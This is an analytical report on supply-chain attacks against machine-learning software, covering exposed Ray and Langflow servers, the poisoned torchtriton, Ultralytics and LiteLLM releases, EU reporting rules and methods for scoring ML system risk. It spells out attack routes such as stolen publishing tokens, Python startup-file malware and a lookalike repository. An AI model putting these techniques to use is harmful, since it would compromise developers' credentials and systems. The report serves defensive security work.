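US agencies are trying to improve how vulnerabilities are recorded. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. On 22 September, CISA published a plan for raising the quality of CVE records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the plan proposes metrics, such as how often a record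 needs correcting after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines for them.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of "products with digital elements" on the EU market, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that the duty also covers products already on sale.

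| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers file these reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the reports go to ENISA and a national response team at the same time. That team normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries but may delay this in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* notes that manufacturers must also inform affected users, and that they face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they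 fail to report.

The warning to users is mainly what helps the mail provider, which may learn within days that attackers are exploiting its inference server. The provider may also have to send reports itself. Mondaq explains that the act generally excludes standalone cloud services, so webmail alone might not be covered. But the act does cover phone apps and any remote processing an app needs for one of its functions, which could include the phishing classifier.

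Much machine-learning software is open source, which the act regulates more lightly. Stewards, the act's term for organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, must report only to the extent that they take part in development. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) gives December 2027 as the start of their duties.

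The act's main obligations begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep an SBOM, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a compliant SBOM could leave out most of a product's packages. Before that date, the act only requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using. NVIDIA would not have had to report the NeMo flaw in 2025 even if this duty had existed, because nobody had found signs of an attack.

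## Attacks that came through third-party components

Nobody had found attackers using the NeMo flaw by December 2025, but attackers have broken into servers through two other machine-learning tools, Ray and Langflow. They found these servers on the internet and got in through features that required no password. In the attacks on LiteLLM, a popular Python package, attackers instead put malicious code into new versions, which users installed themselves.

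An exploitable flaw can remain in a program for years, and the usual remedy is to upgrade. A compromised release, by contrast, does harm as soon as it appears, has no CVE when people install it, and mainly affects those who upgrade quickly.

### Exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads training and other heavy computing over a cluster of machines. Anyone who can reach a cluster's job interface can run any command on it, and by default Ray did not require a password. Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, and it was listed that November as CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

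Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the CVE. It argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, and that it had told users in the documentation to keep clusters inside a controlled network. By this argument, whoever connected a cluster to the internet was at fault. Anyscale described the design fairly, but some vulnerability scanners did not report the CVE because it was labelled "disputed", so an operator could scan an exposed cluster and get no warning. An assessor doesn't need to settle the dispute, because an outsider who can reach the interface controls the cluster either way.

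In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least 5 September 2023, nearly three months before the CVE entry appeared. The attackers used the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. They could also read database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other servers), and tokens for cloud accounts and services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Oligo warned that they could have altered models during training too. In November 2025, it described a second campaign, in which malware spread automatically from one exposed cluster to the next. Oligo reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, which is not a count of those compromised.

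### Langflow and the 20-hour warning

Langflow lets people build language-model applications by connecting boxes on a screen. One of its web addresses checked whether submitted Python code was valid, without requiring a login. To check a function, Langflow defined it, which made Python run some parts of it, such as the expressions that set its default values. An attacker could therefore run a system command by putting it in one of those expressions.

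The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0. The security company Horizon3.ai published the details on 9 April 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its KEV list on 5 May. In June, Trend Micro reported that attackers were using the flaw to add servers to Flodrix, a network of hijacked machines that floods sites with traffic.

The next attack came much sooner after disclosure. On 17 March 2026, an advisory described CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in a Langflow feature that lets visitors run a public application without an account. A visitor could submit their own version of the application containing Python code. The security company Sysdig saw the first attacks within about 20 hours, before anyone had published working attack code, so the attackers probably worked out the method from the advisory. They collected keys and passwords that gave access to connected databases.

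If the mail provider ran Langflow and scanned its systems every Monday, it would have learned of the flaw six days after Tuesday 17 March, long after the attacks began. A firewall or a login page in front of a Langflow or Ray server would have protected it from the start, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

### Poisoned packages before LiteLLM

An early machine-learning case affected people who installed nightly test builds of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and the installer downloaded that copy instead. The malicious copy sent out SSH keys and other files from the user's home folder. The attack used a name collision and left PyTorch's own package unaltered, but victims installed the malware through an official command.

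In December 2024, an attacker put malicious code into official releases of Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images. The attacker gave a code branch a name that contained commands, and the project's automated build ran them. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 then went out through the project's normal publishing process with a cryptocurrency miner inside. Days later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to PyPI, using an old token that nobody had revoked.

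### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language-model services. Companies often run it as a gateway, a central server that holds the company's key for each service and forwards requests. If the mail provider sent doubtful messages to several vendors for a second opinion, it might well use LiteLLM to switch between them, and the server would then hold its keys for every vendor. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the package was downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

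The attack probably began with another security failure, at Aqua Security, which makes the open-source vulnerability scanner Trivy. Aqua disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and replaced its passwords and tokens, but the replacement took several days and Aqua did not revoke all the old ones at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines that ran it.

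LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated pipeline that tests and publishes their software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that pipeline: all its steps shared one environment, the credentials for publishing releases were stored there permanently, and the pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install. They believe that a malicious copy of Trivy read the credentials and sent them to the attackers.

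The exact route is less certain than that account suggests. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* point to a command in the pipeline that always installed the newest Trivy from Aqua's package repository. But Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found in the pipeline's logs that this command had installed the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March. If Trivy was the source, a developer or another job probably fetched the malicious copy from somewhere else. Boost Security found over 230 secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) within reach of the scanning job, so a single run of the malicious copy there would have been enough to expose them.

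The attackers used a stolen credential to upload two finished LiteLLM packages, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, so they did not need to change LiteLLM's source code. The times below come from the maintainers, Boost Security's copy of GitHub's activity records, and an advisory that Openwall (2026) reproduced.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after |
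| About 11:20 | PyPI blocks both versions |
| 11:48 | A researcher posts a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 12:49 | The attackers close the warning from a maintainer's hijacked account |
| 12:58 to 13:01 | They make 70 of the company's private repositories public |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |
| 16:15 | An advisory appears in the Python vulnerability database |

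The attackers also posted spam under the warning to hide it. Of the 334 comments there, 293 were stock phrases such as "Thanks for the tip!", and many of these came from the accounts of real developers whose logins had probably been stolen earlier.

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's main file and ran when a program loaded the gateway. In 1.82.8, the attackers added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads files with this ending every time it starts, mainly to learn where to find packages, but it also executes any line that begins with "import". So on a machine with 1.82.8 installed, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

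The usual reachability test therefore gives the wrong answer here, because version 1.82.8 was dangerous as soon as it was on the disk.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, tokens for Kubernetes (a system that manages containers) and anything stored in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that resembles the project's own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to JFrog's analysis, the malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and install a lasting backdoor.

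The malware was online for 40 minutes. A mistake by the attackers probably cut the attack short. The startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch raised the alarm after this happened to his machine.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week after the March attack. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes a pipeline rebuilt from scratch, with separate environments for each task and credentials that expire quickly. By the autumn, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases also went through a private repository, container images were signed, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

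On 21 October, an attacker nevertheless got the official pipeline to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) says that the pipeline "built, signed and published" it. The maintainers released their analysis of the cause two days later, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises it. Together with IT-Administrator's account of the release itself, it gives this sequence:

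1. On 27 May, someone on the team put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the service and took a GitHub token from it. The service used the token to propose code changes, but the token belonged to an owner of the whole organisation and gave full access to every repository.
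3. The attacker ran build jobs that sent out more secrets, and so obtained similar tokens for two engineers.
4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its rule about the office laptop, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the maintainers' reason, a "temporary push for more frequent releases".
5. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off a protection on the code and change the release instructions. The pipeline now took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`, a difference of one hyphen.
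6. He started the release from one stolen account, approved it from a second, and deleted the pipeline's logs from a third.

The malware was only in the lookalike, so reading the code for version 1.107.0 in the official repository would not have revealed it.

Some early reports describe the token theft differently. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers suspected that the tokens came from the logs of an internal gateway, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, could leave a user's GitHub token. They have since said that some of their early statements were wrong or incomplete and that the analysis of 23 October replaces them.

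Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC (one hour and 44 minutes), in seven builds for Windows, macOS and Linux. Container images with the malware were available from 11:46 to 14:20. The attacker again used Python's startup files. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware could also load more code from a remote server.

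It had more targets than in March. Besides cloud and SSH credentials, it took saved browser logins, cookies and the login files of AI programming tools such as Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On a gateway with a database, it tried to copy the table that stores the company's keys for every language-model service. According to The Vanguard USA, within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could be used to run.

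The startup files also made the malware harder to remove. Pip, the usual tool for removing a Python package, is itself a Python program, so running it would start the malware again. IT-Administrator reports LiteLLM's advice to delete the files from the command line first and preferably rebuild the whole environment. Anyone who had installed the release still had to replace every credential on the machine, since the malware might already have sent them out.

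### Why the Docker images were safe in March and dangerous in October

Many companies run LiteLLM from a ready-made Docker container image. The official image was safe in March because its build never fetched the two bad packages from PyPI. LiteLLM builds the image from its own source code and a file that fixes the exact version of each dependency. A company that built its own image that morning with an unpinned `pip install litellm` could have installed one of the bad packages.

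Fixed dependencies could not have prevented the October attack, because the attacker controlled the source from which the pipeline built the image. The malicious image was labelled `v1.107.0` and also `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, three labels that LiteLLM periodically moves to a newer image. A server set to fetch `main-stable` would have received the malware if it restarted while that label pointed to the malicious image, even if nobody had decided to upgrade. A server set to fetch the previous version by number would not have received it.

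Docker users can also request an image by its digest, a hash of its contents. A digest always refers to the same image, even if someone else later gains control of the tags.

### Downloads and victims

No reliable count of victims exists for either attack. In March, an FBI official wrote of stolen credentials across "likely thousands" of systems. Five months later, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 company domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, according to Help Net Security. The two estimates are close, but a company's domain can appear in stolen data because one supplier or employee had an account there, even if no intruder entered the company's network.

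For October, the security company Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Automated systems make many of those downloads. A single pipeline that rebuilds every ten minutes could account for ten of them, and security companies download new packages to inspect them. The figure could also understate the harm, because it excludes the container images and because a company may download a package once and then distribute it to hundreds of machines from an internal copy.

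### The chance of installing a two-hour release

Two hours sounds short, but automated pipelines rebuild software all day. Suppose a company has 30 pipelines that each install the newest LiteLLM once a day, at independent random times. If a malicious release is online for two hours, each pipeline has a 2/24 chance of installing it, or about 8%. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 2/24)³⁰ ≈ 93%

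On average, two or three of the 30 would install it. The result depends on the time online and the number of unpinned pipelines:

| Time online | 3 unpinned pipelines | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes, as in March | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 1 hour 44 minutes, as on PyPI in October | 20% | 53% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 23% | 58% | 93% |

Even if the company pinned dependencies in 27 of its 30 pipelines, the other three would leave it with a 23% chance of installing a malicious release that was available for two hours. One infected pipeline may be enough for the attacker if it holds the same cloud credentials as the others.

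Real pipelines are less independent than this. If all 30 start at the same time each night, either all of them install the release or none does. If that shared start time is random, the chance of any infection falls to 8%, but the company would have to clean up all 30 pipelines if it happened. Pipelines that rebuild whenever an engineer changes some code run mostly in working hours, and both LiteLLM attacks happened around midday in Europe.

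### Which controls would have worked

| Control | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Too late | Too late |
| Staying on an earlier version, fixed by hash | Would have worked | Would have worked |
| Waiting three days before upgrading | Would have worked | Would have worked |
| Publishing without long-lived tokens | Would probably have stopped the direct upload | In place, and did not help |
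| Signed builds | Would have helped users who refused unsigned packages | In place, and did not help |
| Isolated credentials at LiteLLM | Would probably have stopped the theft | Would have made the theft much less useful |

In March, vulnerability scanners had no advisory until more than five and a half hours after the first malicious version of LiteLLM was uploaded, and by then both malicious versions were gone from PyPI. A scanner can still help engineers find the affected machines the next day, and it would also have found an old copy of Langflow. But scanners are third-party components too, and LiteLLM probably lost its publishing credentials because it gave a scanner access to them.

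Pinned versions protected everyone who did not upgrade. A hash adds protection because a version label can be moved to different code. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it moved 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so even teams that had chosen an old tag got the malware. Specifying the hash of the code they wanted would have prevented this. The list of hashes must also cover indirect dependencies, since LiteLLM warns that some users received the March versions only because another package needed LiteLLM.

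Pinning does not protect a team that upgrades to a compromised version. An engineer who moved to 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October and recorded its hash would have pinned the malware.

Version pins can also keep a team on a vulnerable version. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified release. LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how the gateway checks keys. It affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a company that stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the attack but remained exposed to this flaw.

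A delay before upgrading would have been the most effective single control here. A three-day wait would have kept both LiteLLM attacks out of a company's pipelines, because PyPI removed the releases within two hours. Some installers make this easy by letting a team exclude packages newer than a chosen date. LiteLLM promised a delay for its own dependencies after March.

Waiting also delays fixes. If a company had waited three days to install a fix for a flaw like Langflow's second one, attackers would have had more than two days to use it. The mail provider should let an engineer skip the delay for a security fix, after checking that the warning is genuine. A delay also helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. McMahon found it in March by installing the package. If everyone waited three days, detection would depend on security companies that inspect new releases, and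 they might take longer to notice malware that doesn't crash anything.

LiteLLM has since made the choice harder for some users. It will release fixes for the most severe flaws first to organisations that use its private registry, and to everyone else later. It argues that a published fix now shows attackers how to exploit a flaw before most users have upgraded. The delay may well protect the registry's users, but the rest will run vulnerable software for a while with no advisory to warn them.

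A project can publish without a long-lived token by telling PyPI which repository and workflow may upload its packages. PyPI then gives that workflow a credential that expires within minutes. This probably would have stopped the March attack in the form it took, because the attackers uploaded their packages from outside the pipeline with a stolen credential. In October they worked from inside the pipeline, so the upload came from the authorized workflow. The first two malicious Ultralytics releases got past the same control in 2024, two years before LiteLLM's engineers ran into the problem.

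Signatures failed in October for a similar reason, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release. In March, LiteLLM did not yet sign its images, and the two malicious packages never passed through its pipeline. Users who required a signature from the pipeline would have rejected them, unless the attackers had also stolen the signing key.

A more detailed check might have worked in October. The build record for the container image named `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source, so software that accepted only `BerriAI/litellm` could have refused the image. Few users are likely to have set up such a rule, and an attacker who controls the release instructions may be able to write the correct name in the record next time. In November, LiteLLM switched to signatures that need no stored key. Attackers therefore have no stored signing key to steal, but the change would not have stopped an attacker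 who could start and approve a genuine release.

Isolating credentials limits what an attacker gains from an initial compromise. In March, a scanner that only needed to read source code could apparently access the passwords for publishing it. In October, a service held a token that could alter every repository, although the service only needed to propose changes. If the token had only allowed proposing changes in one repository, the attacker would have needed another way to reach the release process.

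Revoking credentials promptly would also have helped. Aqua left some old tokens working while it replaced the others, Ultralytics overlooked a PyPI token, and LiteLLM left a key active for almost five months after finding it exposed publicly.

The mail provider can apply the same principle to its own machines. The weekly training job doesn't need keys to language-model services, and the pipeline that builds containers doesn't need customers' mail. A gateway is harder to isolate because it has to hold the keys it uses, but the provider can give each key a spending limit and let the server connect only to its vendors' addresses. The connection rule would have blocked the March malware from sending what it stole to models.litellm.cloud, even if every other control had failed.

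## Scoring the three together

Suppose a review of the mail provider's systems finds three weaknesses. Nobody recorded which mailbox each email in the public corpus came from, the drift monitor compares each week only with the week before, and a text-processing library has a known flaw. The team has time to fix only one this month. CVSS and EPSS can rate only the library flaw, because they apply to catalogued flaws and the other two weaknesses don't get CVE numbers.

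Several methods are meant to rate a machine-learning system as a whole. They all weigh how easy an attack would be against how much harm it would do, but some rely far more on the assessor's judgement than others.

### Ratings by discussion

Microsoft's AI security risk assessment lists controls for each stage of a system's life, and the organisation using it rates the impact of not having each one. The likelihood of an attack depends on how easily attackers can reach the model and whether they have a suitable technique. Microsoft suggests that security architects, machine-learning engineers and red teamers fill in a matrix together, and it supplies a sample as a starting point. In the sample, poisoning has a low likelihood and a high impact. The mail provider would have to raise that likelihood because anyone with an account can contribute to its training data.

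Careful teams could still choose different severity levels, because the suggested levels list a model that takes in sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high". A classifier that reads private mail, for example, fits both.

The strictest controls concern lineage. Microsoft wants organisations to check datasets against a hash before use, keep a full copy of the training data, and withdraw any model trained on untracked data until they have matched that data to a known dataset. For model training, it wants engineers to choose models using test data that imitates drift, but its monitoring controls cover only logs. No control deals specifically with third-party packages, though there is general advice to keep supporting systems up to date.

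A team can give the discussion more structure with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody logged), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. *SecMLOps* applies it to a pedestrian-detection system for self-driving cars. It divides the system into 16 parts, such as the image source and data stores, and rates each part for each threat, for 96 ratings in total. Each rating uses a letter for likelihood and a colour for severity. A security engineer judged likelihood from known attack patterns, an architect judged the effect on the system, and an operations engineer estimated the practical consequences.

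*SecMLOps* rates the likelihood of both spoofing and tampering as medium for the supplier of pretrained models and high for the source of raw images. Software libraries have no separate row. STRIDE also has no column for drift that nobody caused, although the paper warns elsewhere that attackers can exploit drift by shifting the data slowly.

This method works well for finding routes an attacker might take. The team followed a tampered model through the system and worked out which later steps would inherit its errors. But another team could choose different letters, and no formula connects them to anything an outsider could check.

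### A formula built on published attacks

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, replace most of the discussion with a questionnaire and a formula. Someone who knows the system answers questions about one type of attacker, such as how easily that person could alter the training data. Software converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and calculates a score for each of a long list of attacks:

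1. It multiplies the numbers for every condition the attack needs. The result is the attack's feasibility, which the software then puts on a logarithmic scale and stretches to run from 0 to 1 across all the attacks.
2. It looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research, giving more weight to experiments that resemble the system.
3. It multiplies feasibility by this success rate to get a likelihood. It does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign, and combines the two.
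4. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

If a digital attack on the phishing classifier had a feasibility of 0.9, a success rate of 0.8 and an impact of 0.9, and no physical version existed, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 10, or about 6.5.

The published formula for impact seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the severity of each type of harm from 1 and multiplies the results, so two harms rated 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Worse harms would lower the score, although Shapira and colleagues write that they should raise it. Subtracting the product from 1 would give 0.9, which fits their description.

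The first step also makes scores hard to compare over time. The software rescales feasibility relative to the easiest and hardest attacks on the list, so a control that halved the feasibility of every attack would hardly change the results. The scores are better for ranking attacks on one system than for showing that the system has become safer.

One of the six systems in the evaluation, a filter for malicious email, closely resembles the phishing classifier. The attacker can send messages and see which ones arrive. In the highest-scoring attack, rated 7.48, the attacker keeps rewriting a message until it gets through. Three of the top five attacks were evasion attacks like this one, and two aimed to extract information about the training data. None of the five was a poisoning attack, although Shapira and colleagues note that retraining might take in emails the attacker had sent.

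The questionnaire covers data validation, the labelling process and how often the model is retrained. It has no questions about third-party packages, so the provider could run a badly outdated inference server without changing any of its scores. It also has none about whether engineers could trace bad data after finding it.

### Sixty-two controls and four rules

Huang and colleagues start from files that an assessor can inspect, such as a list of pinned packages or the settings of an automated scan. The assessor gives each of 62 controls a score from 0 to 3, following written descriptions of each level. These are some that bear on the three risk factors:

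| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable training pipeline (for image models) | None | Partial | Documented | Automated and signed |
| Drift monitor | None | Performance figures only | Drift alarms | Drift alarms that trigger retraining |
| Version pinning | Versions float | Partial | Pinned, without verification | Pinned and verified |
| SBOM | Absent | Written by hand | Automated | Automated and signed |

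The top level for drift monitors is questionable because an attacker can deliberately trigger automatic retraining, yet a provider that has an engineer check the data before each retraining might score only 2. Version pinning has a similar problem, since a company can score 3 for carefully verifying an old version with a known flaw.

The next step links the controls to attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue unrelated to the lineage system called Atlas, lists techniques for attacking AI systems and the mitigations that counter each one. Huang and colleagues decide which controls count as evidence for each mitigation. Mandatory controls are all necessary, so the weakest one sets the limit. Compensating controls can stand in for each other, so only the strongest one counts. The strength of mitigation *m* is

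μ(*m*) = min( lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score )

If a mitigation has no controls of one type, that type counts as 3. For example, a mitigation with mandatory controls that score 3 and 2 and compensating controls that score 0 and 3 has a strength of min(2, 3) = 2, the lower of its lowest mandatory score and its highest compensating score. A compensating control with no alternative works like a mandatory one, because its score is always the highest of its type.

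For each attack technique, some mitigations are core, which means they block something the attack needs or directly disrupt how it works. Others are optional and add further protection. Software then goes down this list and stops at the first rule that applies:

| Feasibility | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 (easiest to attack) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | Every core mitigation is at least 1, and either a core one is exactly 1 or an optional one is 0 |
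| 1 | Every core mitigation is at least 2, and either a core one is exactly 2 or an optional one is 1 |
| 0 (hardest) | Every core mitigation is 3 and every optional one is at least 2 |

Feasibility here describes what an attacker could do against the controls, not how often anyone will try. The system's owner separately rates the impact of each technique from 0 to 3.

### Should a missing SBOM give the worst rating?

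Suppose a technique has one core mitigation, with version pinning and an SBOM as its two mandatory controls. The mail provider has pinned and verified every package, which scores 3, but has no SBOM, which scores 0. The mitigation's strength is min(3, 0) = 0, so feasibility is 3. If an engineer then lists the packages by hand, the SBOM scores 1 and feasibility falls to 2. If the technique had other core mitigations, each would also need a strength of at least 1 for feasibility to fall to 2.

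This seems wrong for a compromised release. A company that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier, clean version by hash would have avoided the malicious releases, whether or not it had an SBOM. Huang and colleagues suggest SBOM generation as a natural core mitigation for supply-chain attacks, alongside pinning and release hashes. But an SBOM doesn't fit their definition of "core" very well, because a list of packages doesn't block or disrupt an attack.

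The argument that an SBOM makes attacks less feasible is stronger for known vulnerabilities. A team can't fix a library it doesn't know it has, and an SBOM may help it find and update the library before an attack. But that depends on a scanner reading the list and an engineer acting on the result. After an attack, an SBOM helps the team find affected machines, which reduces the attack's impact but not its feasibility.

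It would make more sense to treat the SBOM as optional. The table shows what each choice would do to the example, with pinning fixed at 3 and no other mitigations:

| SBOM score | Feasibility if the SBOM is mandatory | If it is a separate, optional mitigation | If it and pinning are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same files can therefore receive the best rating or the worst, depending on a decision made before anyone inspected them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions are policy choices, and store them in a signed, versioned file so that an auditor can see which ones produced a rating.

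The same objection applies to lineage. A good lineage record mainly helps engineers repair damage faster, so it should mostly lower the impact rating. An assessor who enters it only as a control would instead make poisoning look harder to carry out.

### Results on five projects

Huang and colleagues tested the method on frozen copies of five open-source projects. They scored only 15 of the 62 controls because many leave no trace in public code. The 15 included pinning, SBOMs, vulnerability scans and performance monitoring, but not the separate controls for drift monitors and dataset lineage. The trial is therefore most informative about third-party components.

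The 15 controls were enough to rate 54 attack techniques. For each project, the researchers multiplied feasibility by impact and added up the results. They gave every technique an impact of 2, so the index can't exceed 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They then raised up to eight of the controls to 3 on paper, without changing the software, and calculated the index again:

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after |
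|---|---|---|---|
| KServe, a platform for serving models | 198 | 184 | 19 and 19 |
| vLLM, an inference server | 232 | 210 | 25 and 25 |
| TorchServe, an inference server | 268 | 230 | 30 and 25 |
| Ultralytics, an image-recognition package | 298 | 256 | 42 and 38 |
| Cassava Example, a demonstration that classifies plant leaves | 324 | 266 | 54 and 43 |

Every index fell, but the worst-case score stayed at 6 for all five projects, because each still had at least one technique at feasibility 3. Countering these techniques required controls that the researchers had not raised.

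A more realistic experiment had much smaller effects. The researchers added automatic SBOMs and a code scan to their own copies of KServe and vLLM. One technique in each project moved from feasibility 1 to 0, which would lower each index by only 2 points. No technique in either project left level 3, so none was there only because an SBOM was missing.

The ratings also varied between assessors. A second assessor scored KServe and vLLM from the same files and agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores. Eleven of the other 12 differed by a single level, which Huang and colleagues consider unlikely to affect the results much. But in seven of the 12, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. The difference between 0 and 1 matters most, because a single 0 on a mandatory control can push a technique to feasibility 3.

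Changing the policy had an even larger effect. Making every control mandatory gave all five projects a score of 324, both before and after the improvements, so the method could no longer distinguish KServe from a demonstration that had scored 0 on all 15 controls. Treating all controls as interchangeable lowered KServe's index from 192 to 172.

### What the formal proofs establish

Huang and colleagues also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to verify the rules. Fifteen controls alone allow more than a billion combinations of scores, too many for people to check by hand. The solver had to look for a combination that broke one of four requirements:

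- Every rating stays between 0 and 3.
- Every combination of scores produces a rating.
- The software always chooses the highest rule that applies.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible.

None of the 302 checks found a case where improving security worsened a company's score. This is useful assurance, because an evaluator that sometimes penalized improvements would be hard to defend in an audit.

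The proofs do not show that the ratings are right. A rule that defined feasibility as 3 minus the SBOM score and ignored every other control would also pass all four checks.

The fourth requirement helps to expose an odd result. Ultralytics had a higher index than vLLM, 298 against 232, even though it scored at least as well on each of the ten controls that applied to it. The researchers marked the other five controls as not applicable to Ultralytics, including rate limits and access control for its programming interface, presumably because it is a package that people install rather than an online service. The software must have counted at least some of those five as weak, because Ultralytics could not have had the higher index if they had all been ignored or counted as strong. Ultralytics was therefore apparently rated easier to attack because it lacks protections for a service that it doesn't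 offer.

### When one weakness hides another

All four methods mostly rate weaknesses one at a time, but the weaknesses in a working system affect each other, as two examples from the phishing classifier show.

Suppose an engineer updates the text-processing library to fix its known flaw. The old version counted every link in a message, and the new one counts repeated links once. The average number of links falls from 3.1 to 2.2 overnight, the drift monitor raises an alarm, and it looks as if fraudsters have changed their methods. If the team retrains on recent data, the training table will mix counts from both versions, and the new model may learn a difference that has nothing to do with fraud.

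A lineage record can reveal the cause only if it includes the version of every package the preparation script used, for example as a hash of the lock file. The provider's own script has not changed, so a record of its version alone will look normal. With the package versions, engineers can see that the alarm began with the first run under the new library. To confirm the cause, they can process the same 1,000 archived messages with both versions of the library. If the link counts differ, the library caused at least part of the change.

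A team without good lineage records also has a reason to put off security fixes to the library, because each update may change the features and cause alarms. Poor records therefore keep a known vulnerability open for longer.

A compromised package is more dangerous because it can interfere with the lineage and drift evidence. The lineage logger and the drift monitor may load the same packages as the classifier. Malware in one of those packages could change a label before the logger hashes it, or send the monitor last month's scores in place of today's. An assessor would find complete records and no drift alerts, and would probably rate both lineage and drift monitoring highly.

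Treating the controls as independent would badly underestimate this risk. Suppose each of three controls misses a given attack 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that an attacker has compromised a package that all three load and can disable them together. The chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%, about 21 times as high.

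Shapira and colleagues multiply conditions together, and Huang and colleagues take the lowest or highest score. Neither calculation accounts for a package that several controls share. The STRIDE team could describe such a connection in words but would still rate each part of the system separately. NIST's advice to analyse how an attacker could combine several vulnerabilities is therefore worth following whichever method the provider chooses.

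The provider can also reduce the overlap by running the drift monitor on another machine, with as few of the classifier's packages as possible, and having the mail server count quarantined messages independently. If the monitor reports 4,000 quarantined messages and the mail server counts 2,500, at least one count is wrong. To avoid such a mismatch, an attacker would have to falsify both counts in the same way.

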